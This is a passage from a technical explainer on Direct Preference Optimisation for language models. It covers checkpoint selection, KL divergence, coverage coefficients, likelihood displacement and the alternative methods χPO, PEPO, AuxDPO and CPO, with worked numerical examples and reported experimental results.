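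Early stopping seems practical given the timings Barla and colleagues report, although they argue that developers can't monitor the quality of generated responses during training. An epoch on their 8-billion-parameter model took 3.6 hours, while generating and judging responses to all 805 prompts with PEPO took about half an hour on one of their faster GPUs. DPO generates responses faster than PEPO, so testing every epoch would add at most about a seventh to the training time. Measuring KL on the same responses needs only one more pass through each model.

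### Choosing when to stop

The procedure for choosing β, which compares policies by their measured net gain and includes the reference as a candidate, also works for choosing when to stop. It needs a few additions:

1. Save checkpoints at doubling intervals, such as after 50, 100, 200 and 400 updates, and at the end of each epoch. In the training-time example, the best checkpoint on such a schedule has at least 94% of the peak net gain.
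2. Test every checkpoint on the same prompts and compare them prompt by prompt. Differences on the same prompts are usually less noisy than two separate averages.
3. Stop training when the net gain has fallen at two successive checkpoints by more than the standard error of the difference.

If sampling from every checkpoint takes too much compute, developers can use the log-probabilities of held-out preferred responses to help choose which ones to test. Rafailov and colleagues explain that when the reference has been fine-tuned on preferred responses, the average fall in these log-probabilities approximates KL(π_ref ‖ π). The net gain uses the KL in the opposite direction, but this one can be estimated without new samples. They found that win rates rose and then fell as this distance grew. A modest fall in these log-probabilities is therefore no reason to stop training, and some fall may be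 necessary for improvement.

Early checkpoints need a reward measure that controls for length. Rafailov and colleagues found that length explained more of the implicit reward in runs that stayed close to the reference policy, particularly for small models. A judge that favours long responses could therefore make an early checkpoint look better than it is.

When the best checkpoint occurs also suggests what to change. In the 2024 study, the runs that moved furthest from the reference policy peaked after a quarter of an epoch, so stopping there would have left three-quarters of the comparisons unused. A lower learning rate or a higher β would allow training on all the data before the run reached the same KL. If the peak comes after several epochs, the model has already trained on every comparison several times, and new comparisons are more likely to help than further training.

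A developer can estimate what new comparisons would add by training on a quarter, half and all of the existing data, choosing the best checkpoint each time. Suppose the best net gains are 0.20, 0.30 and 0.38. The two doublings added 0.10 and 0.08, so another would probably add slightly less than 0.08. The developer can then decide whether that gain is worth the cost of labelling enough comparisons to double the data.

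## Losses from responses the preference data does not cover

More comparisons help only if they include or resemble the responses the trained policy produces. DPO can satisfy every preference in its dataset while moving probability to responses that nobody compared. This increases KL without evidence that reward improves.

### How a low loss can hide a large KL

In the earlier three-response example, the policy that gave A 2%, B 1% and C 97% had a KL of 2.10 nats, although no preference pair included C. That figure depends on how likely C was under the reference. If A and B share the rest of the reference's probability equally, the same trained policy gives:

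| Reference's probability of C | Margin | KL from reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.69 | 2.10 |
| 0.1% | 0.69 | 6.57 |
| One in a million | 0.69 | 13.27 |
| One in a trillion | 0.69 | 26.67 |

The loss is identical in every row, and the KL has no upper limit. Song and colleagues prove more generally that if the data leave some responses uncovered, a policy can fit the preferences accurately and still have an unbounded KL. With any positive weight on the KL, there is then no limit to how negative the policy's net gain can be. Collecting more comparisons of A with B wouldn't help.

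*C2-DPO* gives another explanation for the gap. It derives the DPO loss from an optimisation problem whose KL penalty applies only to the responses in the dataset. The optimal policy for that problem tends to lower the probabilities of both the preferred and rejected responses.

A simple version of such a problem shows why. Charge λ × π(y) × ln[π(y) / π_ref(y)] for A and B, charge nothing for C, and let C have a reward of zero. Moving a little probability between C and either of the others leaves the objective unchanged when

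π(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y) / λ − 1)

The margin between A and B is then their reward difference divided by λ, as in the usual derivation, so substituting it into the Bradley-Terry model gives the same loss. But the probability of any response with a reward below λ falls. The full KL can't be negative, but the part that comes from A and B alone can. That part is lowest when each has 1/e (37%) of its reference probability, so the partial penalty favours lowering the probability of the responses it was meant to keep close to the reference.

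With λ = 1, let the rewards be 0.5 for A and 0 for B, and let the reference give each a probability of 45%. A then falls to 27% and B to 17%, while C rises from 10% to 56%. Expected reward falls by 0.09 and the full KL is 0.67 nats, so the net gain is −0.76. The usual problem, with a full KL penalty, has the same DPO loss, but the net gain of its optimal policy is never negative. A developer therefore can't tell from minimising the loss which of the two problems a run has solved.

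### Why both probabilities can fall

The preferred response's probability can fall during training, which researchers often call likelihood displacement. Asadi, Han and colleagues (2025), in *C-3DPO*, trace this to too few constraints, because each pair has two probabilities and the loss fixes only the ratio between them. In an example adapted from theirs, the reference gives the preferred response 2% and the rejected one 1%, and the loss is lowest when the preferred response is 20 times as likely as the rejected one. Probabilities of 40% and 2% satisfy this, but so do 0.1% and 0.005%, which make the preferred response less likely than it was under the reference.

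This explains why both probabilities are free to fall, but not why they do. Suppose a model had a separate adjustable score for every whole response and turned the scores into probabilities with a softmax. A small training step on one pair would raise the preferred response's score by h and lower the rejected one's by h. The change in the preferred response's log-probability would be

h × (1 − π(y_w | x) + π(y_l | x))

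This is never negative, so in such a model training on a pair can't reduce the probability of its preferred response. Displacement in a language model must come largely from parameters that responses share. The two responses in a pair often share much of their wording, so a step that makes the rejected one less likely can also make the preferred one less likely.

*Rethinking DPO* (2025) argues that the term for the rejected response can come to dominate training. The logarithm is steeper at small values, so once the rejected response is unlikely, taking a little more probability from it widens the margin far more than giving the same amount to the preferred response. The paper also reports an experiment confirming that probability shifts to responses unlike those in the dataset.

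The optimal policy lowers both probabilities if both responses in a pair are poor and the model can write something better. Asadi and colleagues propose a constraint to prevent both from falling. They penalise changes in the sum of the two log-probabilities, and prove that if the constraint holds exactly, the preferred response gains probability and the rejected one loses it. Their method beat DPO on MT-Bench, a benchmark of multi-turn conversation, with models of up to 13 billion parameters. But when both responses are bad, the constraint still keeps the policy from making both less likely.

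### Detecting the shift

Developers can't detect displacement from the margin alone, so they should log the two log-ratios that make it up. Many training programs record these, multiplied by β, as the "rewards" of the chosen and rejected responses. With β = 0.1, a chosen reward of −1.5 means that the preferred response has lost 15 nats of log-probability and is about three million times less likely than under the reference. Logging the same figures for held-out pairs is also useful, because memorisation can keep the training responses likely after similar responses have become unlikely.

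Samples from the reference provide a second check. When y is sampled from the reference, the expected value of π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) is exactly 1, because the trained policy's probabilities sum to 1. In the row of the table where C has one chance in a million, a thousand reference samples would almost certainly contain only A and B, and the average ratio would be 0.03 because the other 97% of the trained policy's probability is on responses the sample missed. With long responses the ratios vary enormously, so the average is only a rough guide, and any policy tens of nats from its reference will have a very low average.

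Neither check shows whether the new responses are any good. For that, someone has to sample from the trained policy:

1. Generate responses to held-out prompts and compute each one's log-ratio, summed over the whole response.
2. Sort them by log-ratio and read those with the highest values. These are the responses that training has promoted most, and the likeliest to be unlike anything in the dataset.
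3. Have a judge compare them with the reference's responses to the same prompts.

If quality is worst among the responses with the highest log-ratios, poor coverage is a likely cause.

### Coverage coefficients

Theorists measure how well a dataset represents a policy with a coverage coefficient. Let π_data be the distribution that produced the responses in the dataset. Then

C(π) = average of π(y | x) / π_data(y | x) over responses y sampled from π

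The coefficient is 1 if the policy matches the data source, and it grows as the policy favours responses that are rare in the data. The single-policy coefficient is the value for one chosen comparator, such as the reference or the optimal policy. The all-policy coefficient is the largest value for any policy that training could produce. Suppose the dataset's responses are 60% A, 39.9% B and 0.1% C:

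| Policy | Coverage coefficient |
|---|---|
| Same as the data source | 1 |
| Always A | 1.67 |
| 90% A, 10% C | 11.4 |
| Always B | 2.51 |
| Always C | 1,000 |

The all-policy coefficient is 1,000, even if A is clearly the best response and no sensible policy would choose C. The number of comparisons needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the coefficient in the guarantee. To compete with "always A", a method that needs all-policy coverage could therefore require about 600 times as much data as one that needs coverage of only that policy. As Barla and colleagues explain, DPO needs all-policy coverage.

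If the preference data are sampled from the reference policy, the coefficient is at least e raised to the policy's KL from the reference. The smaller DPO policy in *REBEL* has a KL of 29.6 nats, so its coefficient would be at least 7 trillion.

The coverage coefficient can also be far larger than the KL suggests, which is why the KL penalty protects poorly against errors in the learned reward. Suppose the learned reward has a root-mean-square error of 0.01 over the reference's responses, and all of that error comes from overstating the reward of one response with a probability of one in a million. The learned reward for that response is then 10 too high. A policy that gives the response a probability of 10% has a KL of only 1.06 nats, so the penalty is 0.11 at a KL weight of 0.1, but the learned reward overstates the policy's expected reward by 1. The policy's coverage coefficient is about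 10,000, and its square root times the root-mean-square error is about 1, which matches the overstatement.

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, prove the general result that, up to a constant, the average reward error under a policy is at most the error on the data times the square root of the policy's coverage coefficient. They conclude that a method should penalise the coefficient itself.

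### What the guarantees imply for net gain

Barla and colleagues bound PEPO's regularised utility directly. With high probability, it falls short of any comparator's by at most an amount proportional to √(C / N), where C is the comparator's coverage coefficient and N is the number of comparisons. When the KL weight is large, a second bound shrinks in proportion to 1/N, although it depends on the comparator's largest probability ratio instead of the average.

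A guarantee that applies to every comparator includes the reference, but this only limits how far the policy can fall below it. Improvement requires a comparator whose own net gain exceeds the bound, and as with the earlier error bounds, the optimal policy may not qualify. Suppose the bound is 0.05 × √C:

| Comparator | Its net gain | Coverage coefficient | Bound on the shortfall | Guaranteed net gain |
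|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0 | 1 | 0.050 | −0.050 |
| Modest improvement | 0.100 | 2 | 0.071 | +0.029 |
| Optimal policy | 0.120 | 10 | 0.158 | −0.038 |

Only the middle row shows a proven improvement. A guarantee covering all policies would use the table's largest coefficient in every row. With a coefficient of 1,000, the bound would be 1.58, which proves nothing useful about any of the three.

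All of these bounds are too large to give useful numerical guarantees for language models. The PEPO bound assumes a finite table of prompts and responses, and it grows with the number of possible responses, which is about 10^249 even when responses are only 53 tokens long. The theorems are more useful as reasons to expect one method to be less fragile than another.

### Chi-squared preference optimisation

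Huang and colleagues change one function in the DPO loss. Write ρ for the ratio π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x). DPO scores each response by β ln ρ, while chi-squared preference optimisation (χPO) scores it by

β × (ρ + ln ρ)

The χPO loss is −ln σ of the difference between the two responses' scores, with that difference clipped to a fixed range. The underlying objective subtracts β times the KL and β times the chi-squared divergence from expected reward. When the data come from the reference, the chi-squared divergence is half the coverage coefficient minus a constant. Since β weights both divergences together, an evaluator still has to choose λ, the weight on KL alone, separately.

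In the three-response example with β = 1, DPO gives both trained policies a loss of 0.41. χPO gives a loss of 0.23 to the policy that leaves C's probability unchanged and 0.40 to the one that moves almost all the probability to C. The χPO losses differ because the added ρ gives a lower loss for raising the preferred response to 1.33 times its reference probability than for keeping the same ratio between two tiny probabilities.

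χPO still sees only the responses in the pairs, so a policy could bring its loss down by widening the margin while C keeps most of the probability. The theorem excludes such policies by assuming that the difference in score between any two responses is bounded, including responses outside the dataset. In the example, C and B differ by 15.8, far more than a reward range of 1 or 2 would justify. The clipping in the training loss can't enforce the assumption on a response that never appears there.

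The theorem limits the shortfall in true reward, and does not count KL. For any comparator with coverage coefficient C, the shortfall has three parts:

- an estimation error, proportional to √(C / n) for n comparisons
- a bias from the penalty, proportional to β × C
- an overoptimisation error, proportional to 1 / (β × n)

The best β balances the last two, but it depends on C, which developers don't know in advance. The theorem also assumes that the responses in the dataset come from the reference policy and that the model can represent χPO's target policy.

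If rewards span R, the KL of the ideal χPO policy is at most ln(1 + R/β). The average of ρ over the reference's responses is 1, so at least one response has ρ ≤ 1 and therefore ρ + ln ρ ≤ 1. Under the ideal policy, ρ + ln ρ differs between any two responses by at most R/β, so it is at most 1 + R/β for every response. This means ρ is also at most 1 + R/β, which gives the limit on KL. With R = 1 and β = 0.05, the limit is 3.0 nats, compared with 20 for ideal DPO.

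#### A worked example with an unlucky estimate

Huang and colleagues illustrate the method with four responses. With n = 10, the reference gives them 50%, 5%, 5% and 40%. The first has a reward of 0.5 and the last a reward of 0. One of the two rare responses has a reward of 1 and the other 0, but the learner doesn't know which. With 10 comparisons of responses sampled from the reference, there is a 12% chance that neither rare response appears, and the data then can't settle the matter. Suppose the learned reward favours the wrong one. These are the results at a price of 0.1 per nat, calculated from their formulas:

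| β | DPO: rise in reward | DPO: KL | DPO: net gain | χPO: rise in reward | χPO: KL | χPO: net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.27 | 2.61 | −0.53 | +0.06 | 0.63 | about 0 |
| 0.2 | −0.08 | 1.11 | −0.19 | +0.06 | 0.24 | +0.04 |
| 0.5 | +0.03 | 0.18 | +0.02 | +0.03 | 0.04 | +0.03 |

At β = 0.1, DPO assigns 94% probability to a worthless response that appears in no comparison. The first response's probability falls from 50% to 6% and the last's from 40% to almost zero, so every response in the dataset becomes less likely. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the restricted set of reward functions, which lets the model extrapolate confidently to responses it has no data on. χPO raises the first response's probability to 72%.

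The table shows only the case where the guess is wrong. When the guess is right, DPO gains much more than χPO because it commits more heavily to the guess. If each guess is equally likely, the average net gain at β = 0.1 is −0.06 for DPO and +0.13 for χPO. At β = 0.5 the order reverses, with +0.09 for DPO and +0.05 for χPO, because χPO's extra caution reduces its average gain when β is already high.

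#### The summarisation experiment

Huang and colleagues compared the two methods on Reddit summaries, using a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model and GPT-4o as the judge. The table gives each final policy's win rate against a common baseline, with the standard error over three seeds:

| β | Epochs | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% ± 1.3 | 55.8% ± 2.1 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% ± 0.6 | 50.3% ± 0.8 |
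| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% ± 1.6 | 38.0% ± 0.7 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% ± 1.6 | 14.7% ± 3.9 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% ± 2.3 | 3.4% ± 1.5 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% ± 0.8 | 0.5% ± 0.2 |

With the standard settings in the first row, the difference is well within the noise. χPO's advantage is that it degrades less when β is too low or training is too long, though at β = 0.05 its win rate still fell by about 8 points between the second and fourth epochs.

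They also measured KL during two epochs of training, averaged over two seeds, and found it much lower for χPO than for DPO at the same β. If win rates reflect average reward, χPO's higher win rate and lower KL give it a larger net gain than DPO, however heavily KL is weighted. Whether either method improved on the reference is less certain because they don't report the reference's win rate. In *REBEL*, a slightly larger supervised model won 24.9% of its comparisons with human summaries. If this reference's win rate was close to that, all three DPO policies at β = 0.005 were worse than the reference even before subtracting a KL penalty, while every χPO policy had a higher reward than the reference.

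### PEPO

χPO uses the reference's probabilities to decide which rewards to trust, which makes sense only if the reference resembles the source of the data. Barla and colleagues designed PEPO (pessimistic ensemble-based preference optimisation) for datasets like UltraFeedback, where other models wrote the responses. PEPO judges uncertainty by whether models trained on separate data agree.

It splits the comparisons into L disjoint subsets and trains one small adapter on each, with a DPO loss that asks for slightly smaller margins. To combine the models, it takes the lowest probability that any of them gives a response and rescales the results to sum to 1. (The exact method first adjusts each model by a factor that depends on the prompt.) Suppose two models give A, B and C these probabilities:

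| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 50% | 10% | 40% |
| Second model | 45% | 50% | 5% |
| Lowest | 45% | 10% | 5% |
| Combined policy | 75% | 17% | 8% |

Most of the extra probability that the first model gives C disappears in the combined policy, because the second model doesn't raise C's probability too. The combined policy is optimal when each response's reward is the lowest of the models' implicit rewards and the KL penalty is β.

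There are too many possible responses to add up their lowest probabilities, but rejection sampling avoids the need to. The program samples a response from the first model and accepts it with probability equal to the response's lowest probability under any of the models, divided by its probability under the first model. If it rejects the response, it samples again. It would accept A 90% of the time, B always and C 12.5% of the time, for an overall rate of 60%. For speed, Barla and colleagues mostly used an approximation that takes the lowest probability of each next token instead of each whole response.

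The method can fail if the models make the same mistake. They all start from the same reference, so they may extrapolate in the same way to a response that none has seen. The theorem also requires the number of models to be at least 3.5 times the logarithm of a quantity that includes the square of the number of possible responses. For 53-token responses, this is about 4,000 models. The experiments used two to four, so their success is little evidence that the theorem's reasoning applies.

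#### A small test of unknown data sources

Barla and colleagues tested the methods on a problem with three responses, whose average rewards were 1, 1.5 and 1. The best response made up 93% of the data. When the reference matched the data, χPO and PEPO both beat DPO. They then used a reference that assigned 99.95% probability to one of the worse responses and 0.025% to the best. χPO failed because it treated the best response as uncertain, while PEPO found it.

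This test used a β of 0.001, so the KL penalty was very small. Always giving the best response raises the reward by 0.5 at a KL of 8.3 nats, a net gain only if the penalty is below about 0.06 per nat. At a penalty of 0.1 per nat, the original reference scores higher than that policy. The mismatch also weakens PEPO's guarantee against falling below the reference, because the reference's own coverage coefficient is about 33 instead of 1.

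#### Results and cost on language models

On UltraFeedback, PEPO's win rate against the initial model rose and then levelled off instead of falling as DPO's did, with three models in the ensemble for the 8-billion-parameter Llama and two for the 7-billion-parameter models. Barla and colleagues also compared it with χPO and with DPO plus a supervised loss, another proposed defence against overoptimisation. Huang and colleagues prove that the supervised loss can fail without an assumption about the policy class that language models don't satisfy. The last column converts PEPO's win rate into log-odds, and the win rates are each method's best over the epochs tested:

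| Model | PEPO | χPO | DPO plus supervised loss | PEPO's approximate rise in reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 76.1% | 70.7% | 69.7% | 1.16 |
| Mistral 7B | 87.2% | 82.8% | 72.4% | 1.92 |

Choosing the best epoch on the same prompts slightly inflates every method's win rate. Barla and colleagues also report good results for PEPO with Yi-34B, which suggests that the benefit isn't confined to small models. All these results are win rates, with no figures for KL or net gain. With a KL penalty of 0.05 per nat, PEPO would have a net gain over its reference if its KL was below about 23 nats for Llama and 38 for Mistral. Its lead over χPO on Llama is 0.28 in log-odds, which an extra 5.5 nats would cancel.

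The KL would be easy to measure. The token-level version has explicit next-token probabilities, so the Rao-Blackwellised estimator applies directly. With exact rejection sampling, a response's probability is the lowest adjusted probability divided by the acceptance rate for its prompt. The evaluator can estimate that rate from the attempts. Most of the reported results used temperature 0, so the earlier cautions about temperature apply.

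PEPO's members share one frozen backbone, so each extra member needs memory only for its adapter. For the 8B model, an epoch took 0.9 hours with four members training in parallel on four GPUs, compared with 3.6 hours for one model trained on all the data. The total computation was therefore about the same.

PEPO takes a lot of compute to generate responses, because every member has to process every token and exact rejection sampling adds repeated attempts. As training continued, the acceptance rate fell towards zero, and most responses reached the limit of about 16 attempts. Evaluating 805 prompts this way took about 80 hours on one A100 GPU, compared with 1.25 hours for the token-level version. A less strict rule, based on the members' average probability minus a small multiple of their standard deviation, accepted about 80% of attempts and took about 4 hours. PEPO also does not produce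 a single set of weights that a developer could train further, so it suits only the last stage of training.

### Sampling fresh responses

χPO and PEPO make better use of a fixed dataset. Sampling from the current policy during training deals with the problem more directly, because a response that gains probability soon begins to appear in the samples. If training has raised C to 5%, a batch of 100 samples will include it 99.4% of the time.

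Penalising the KL requires only unlabelled samples. In the experiment by Song and colleagues described earlier, this penalty reduced the KL by 17.8 nats and slightly raised the win rate. Counting each nat of KL as 0.05, the net gain increased by at least 0.89. They measured both KL and win rate, so the improvement over plain DPO is clear, but the figures don't establish that the policy beat its reference. Without labels, it is also impossible to tell whether C is a good response, so the penalty discourages C even if it is better than A.

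Labelling the fresh responses supplies the missing comparisons. If a judge finds C worse than A, the next DPO update lowers C's probability, and if C is better, the label is evidence for moving the policy towards it. The online policies that did better than offline ones at the same KL were trained with such labels. This method requires developers to generate responses and have them judged throughout training. Using a reward model as the judge makes the labels easy to obtain, but its own training data may not cover the new responses either.

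Fresh sampling can still miss good responses that the current policy almost never produces. Huang and colleagues note that fully online methods can avoid coverage conditions only if they explore actively. This limitation matters less when the goal is to improve on the reference with a moderate KL divergence, since making such rare responses likely usually requires a divergence of many nats. A developer with a fixed labelling budget should therefore spend some of it on the trained policy's own responses. Those labels can correct the next round of training, and they also measure the reward that the net gain depends on.

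## Losses that remain with unlimited preference data

Unlimited comparisons of every response would remove the estimation errors behind most of the losses described so far, but DPO could still end with lower regularised utility than its reference. This can happen when the model can't represent the true reward, or when the people comparing the responses disagree. Yang and colleagues describe another failure, in which the reference strongly favours the rejected response, but this often isn't a loss in regularised utility.

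### A model that cannot express the true reward

A language model has billions of parameters but far more possible responses, so it can't set every response's implicit reward independently. There may then be no setting of the parameters that matches the true reward. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) work out what DPO learns instead in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*.

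Suppose people choose the first response in a pair with probability p, and the model's implicit rewards predict a probability of q. With unlimited comparisons, the average loss on that pair is

−p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q) = constant + KL(p ‖ q)

Here KL(p ‖ q) is the divergence between two coin flips with those probabilities, not between two policies. Over the whole dataset, DPO therefore minimises

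sum over pairs of (number of comparisons) × KL(p ‖ q)

Gopalan and colleagues call this a weighted projection. DPO finds the expressible reward function closest to the true one, giving more weight to pairs that people compared more often. If the model can match every p, the sum reaches zero and the weights don't matter. Otherwise, DPO fits the common pairs more closely by fitting the rare ones less closely.

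#### An example with one parameter

In their example, a prompt has three responses with true rewards of 1, 2 and 0, which we can call fair, good and poor. The model has a single parameter θ, and its probabilities are proportional to e^θ for fair, e^(−θ) for good and 1 for poor. The reference has θ = 0, so each response starts with probability one third. Any change in θ that makes fair more likely also makes good less likely.

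At β = 2, fitting each pair on its own would require a different θ:

| Pair | True reward difference | Margin | θ that fits this pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair over poor | 1 | θ | 0.5 |
| Good over fair | 1 | −2θ | −0.25 |
| Good over poor | 2 | −θ | −1 |

If almost all the comparisons are between fair and poor responses, DPO settles at about θ = 0.5. This raises the probability of a fair response to 51% and cuts that of a good one to 19%. Expected reward falls from 1 to about 0.88 and the KL is about 0.08 nats, so DPO does worse than its reference policy at every non-negative weight on KL. The net gain is −0.12 at a weight of 0 and −0.28 at a weight of 2.

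The reference gives every response a reasonable probability, so poor coverage isn't the cause. More comparisons in the same proportions would only bring θ closer to 0.5. Changing β doesn't help either, because θ ends near 1/β, and expected reward is below 1 for every positive θ. Stopping early or mixing the trained policy with the reference makes θ smaller but still positive.

Changing the proportions does help. If the other two pairs are equally common, DPO moves the wrong way only when comparisons of fair with poor make up more than about 65% of the data. Gopalan and colleagues ran the example with two sets of counts. Their DPO results match the exact minimum of the loss at β = 1, so the last two columns, which are calculations from their results, use a price of 1:

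| Comparisons | Method | θ | Expected reward | KL (nats) | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 of fair with poor, 5 of each other pair | DPO | 0.40 | 0.895 | 0.051 | −0.16 |
| 50 of fair with poor, 5 of each other pair | IPO | 0.10 | 0.969 | 0.003 | −0.03 |
| 50 of fair with poor, 5 of each other pair | AuxDPO | −0.50 | 1.199 | 0.079 | +0.12 |
| 10 of each pair | DPO | −0.43 | 1.17 | 0.059 | +0.11 |
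| 10 of each pair | AuxDPO | −0.50 | 1.20 | 0.079 | +0.12 |

IPO loses less than DPO on the unbalanced data only because it moves less.

#### Two-stage RLHF and AuxDPO

Two-stage RLHF can avoid the problem because it doesn't require the policy to represent the reward. A separate reward model first learns that the rewards are 1, 2 and 0, regardless of how often each pair is compared. The second stage then maximises regularised utility over the policies the model can express. These include the reference, so exact optimisation can't end with lower utility than the reference has. With a KL coefficient of 2, the best θ is about −0.33, which raises the reward to 1.13 at a KL of 0.036 nats, for a net gain of 0.055. This assumes that the reward model is accurate and that reinforcement learning finds the optimum, neither of which is certain in practice.

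AuxDPO, the correction that Gopalan and colleagues propose, keeps the single training stage of DPO but adds an adjustable offset δ to each response's implicit reward:

AuxDPO loss = −ln σ(β × margin + δ(y_w) − δ(y_l))

With unrestricted offsets, the loss could explain every preference without changing the policy at all. AuxDPO therefore allows only offsets that satisfy

average of δ(y) × ∇ ln π_ref(y | x) over the reference's responses = 0

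Adding such an offset to the true reward wouldn't change RLHF's first step away from the reference. The offsets can therefore fit the part of the reward that the policy can't represent, while θ has to fit the rest.

In the example, the gradients for fair, good and poor are 1, −1 and 0, so the constraint forces fair and good to have the same offset. An offset of 1.5 for both, with β × θ = −0.5, gives total rewards of 1, 2 and 0. These fit every pair exactly, so the proportions of the comparisons no longer matter. At β = 2, θ is −0.25 and the net gain, with KL given a weight of 2, is 0.052, close to the best possible 0.055. At β = 1 the gap is wider, with a net gain of 0.121 out of a possible 0.154, because the method relies on an approximation that is accurate only near the reference policy.

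The theory is harder to apply to a large model. A batch contains only a few responses, and the model has billions of gradient components for each, so zeros may be the only offsets that satisfy the constraint exactly, and with zeros AuxDPO is just DPO. Gopalan and colleagues therefore add a soft penalty for violating the constraint and a small reward for keeping the offsets away from zero. Improvements in large models may be due partly to these choices and partly to the theory. The method also used more memory, about 82 GiB instead of 29 GiB on most of the GPUs in their 8-billion-parameter runs.

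#### Results on language models

They tested AuxDPO on three models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. On MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of difficult multiple-choice questions, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model initially answered 25.4% correctly. After training on UltraFeedback, it scored 27.1% with DPO and 39.3% with AuxDPO. DPO made it worse in some subjects, including history, where its score fell from 38.1% to 32.6%. When trained on some of the benchmark's own questions and tested on others, it scored 46.6% with DPO and 52.0% with AuxDPO.

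These accuracies don't include the KL penalty, and Gopalan and colleagues don't report the KL. If a correct answer scores 1 and each nat of KL subtracts 0.01, the DPO model trained on UltraFeedback beats its reference only if its KL is below 1.7 nats. The limit for AuxDPO is 13.9 nats. Their other tests measure how often the model gives the preferred or correct response a higher probability than another response, which is a poor guide to how well it writes.

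AuxDPO had a particularly clear advantage when only the model's last layer, or a small adapter in it, was trained. This fits the theory, since those models can express fewer reward functions.

#### Recognising the problem

A developer with this problem would see results change a lot when the mix of pairs changes, even with plenty of data. To check, they can train a separate reward model on the same comparisons and compare it with DPO's implicit reward on held-out pairs. If the separate model predicts rare kinds of pair much better, the policy's limited capacity is a likely cause, although differences in training could also explain the gap.

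The most direct remedy is to train more of the model's parameters. Another is to sample both responses in each pair from the reference. When reward differences are small, KL(p ‖ q) is roughly proportional to the squared error in the predicted reward difference, so DPO becomes a least-squares fit. In the example, fitting to pairs from the reference gives θ = −0.5/β, the same solution as AuxDPO. This explains why DPO did nearly as well as AuxDPO on the balanced data. If new comparisons are too expensive, giving more weight to the rare pairs in the existing data may have a similar effect.

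### A reference that strongly favours the rejected response

Because the regularised optimum only tilts the reference towards reward, it still favours the worse response whenever

ln[π_ref(worse) / π_ref(better)] > (reward difference) / λ

Suppose the better response has a reward of 1 and the worse one 0, and the reference gives the better one only 5%. The left side is 2.94, so at a price of 1 the optimum still favours the worse response:

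| Policy | Probability of the better response | Rise in reward | KL (nats) | Net gain at price 1 | Net gain at price 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 5% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Optimum at price 1 | 12.5% | 0.075 | 0.043 | +0.032 | +0.071 |
| Equal probabilities | 50% | 0.450 | 0.830 | −0.380 | +0.367 |

With unlimited comparisons and β = 1, ideal DPO reaches the policy in the second row. That policy improves on the reference but still gives the worse response seven times out of eight.

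Yang and colleagues count this as a failure because they want the trained policy to give the preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one. They call policies that have improved on the reference but still fail this test an "undesirable solution space". Regularised utility has no such threshold. With a KL weight of 1, raising the better response's probability to 50% adds a KL penalty larger than the gain, so the policy ends up worse than the reference. With a weight of 0.1, the gain is much larger than the penalty. The disagreement is therefore about how much the reference's preferences should count, and an evaluator who finds the 12.5% policy unacceptable probably uses a KL weight well below 1.

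#### Is DPO equivalent to RLHF only under a condition?

They go further in their theorem, claiming that DPO and RLHF optimise the same objective only if the optimal policy favours the preferred response in every pair. To prove this, they take a pair that violates the condition, increase the margin beyond its value at the RLHF optimum, and show that the DPO loss falls.

But the proof counts only the comparisons that the better response won. In the example, the worse response wins 27% of comparisons, and those add more to the loss as the margin grows. When both outcomes are counted, the loss is lowest at a margin of 1, which is also the RLHF optimum. One-sided labels can make DPO's optimum differ from RLHF's, as in the single-comparison example, but this happens with any reference, including one that already favours the better response.

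The warning about slow training is more useful. Suppose β = 0.1 and the reference's log-probability is 50 lower for the preferred response than for the rejected one. By the time training has made the two equally likely, the gradient factor σ(−β × margin) has fallen from 0.5 to 0.007, so a run of limited length may stop before then. If the initial gap is only 5, the factor falls to 0.38.

#### How common reversed pairs are

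Yang and colleagues tested their condition on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and found that 45.5% of preference pairs violated it at β = 0.1. This estimate depends on how the rewards are scaled. The average reward difference divided by β was only 0.20, so the average difference itself was 0.02. Under Bradley-Terry, the preferred response would then win only 50.5% of the time, so the scores probably need rescaling. But the reference's log-ratios had a standard deviation of 46.7, so even with an average reward difference of 1, roughly 37% of pairs would violate the condition if the log-ratios were about normally distributed.

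The reversed pairs matter less than this percentage suggests. A longer response usually has a lower probability, so a good, detailed answer can easily be e^50 times less likely than a short, bad one. Both may be so unlikely that the model would never write either. Reversing their order has little bearing on the responses users will see. Moving probability between whole classes of response, such as correct and incorrect answers, can matter a great deal.

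#### Constrained preference optimisation

Yang and colleagues propose constrained preference optimisation (CPO), which adds a reward for favouring the preferred response in each pair, with weight γ, to the RLHF objective. After an approximation, the loss becomes

CPO loss = −ln σ(β × margin − extra)

extra = γ × [1 / π_ref(y_w | x) + 1 / π_ref(y_l | x)]

The extra term in CPO raises the loss's target margin, especially when the reference gives either response a low probability. The CPO paper proves that a large enough γ makes the policy favour the preferred response in every pair. In the example with β = 1, the threshold is a γ of about 0.092, at which the policy gives the two responses equal probability. The policy's net gain is then −0.38 with a KL weight of 1 and +0.37 with a KL weight of 0.1. Lowering β to 0.34 in ordinary DPO would produce the same policy. With many pairs, CPO differs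 from lowering β because it raises the target margin more for some pairs than for others.

Developers should check how the published code scales the probabilities. If the formula is applied as written, a response with a probability of e^(−100) adds about 10^43 to the bracket, far too much for the γ of 0.25 that the experiments used.

On AlpacaEval 2, the length-controlled win rate was 13.5% for the initial Llama model, 25.1% after DPO and 26.6% after CPO. In log-odds, the improvement over the reference is 0.77 for DPO and 0.84 for CPO. With a KL penalty of 0.05 per nat, CPO would lose its lead if its KL were 1.5 nats higher than DPO's, but the KL was not reported for either policy.

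They also made the reference worse on purpose, by fine-tuning it on rejected responses from 20%, 30% or 40% of the dataset, and then trained on the remaining pairs:

| Share used to worsen the reference | Pairs violating the condition | DPO win rate | CPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 52.9% | 17.2% | 27.6% |
| 30% | 56.8% | 15.5% | 27.4% |
| 40% | 60.0% | 16.0% | 24.3% |

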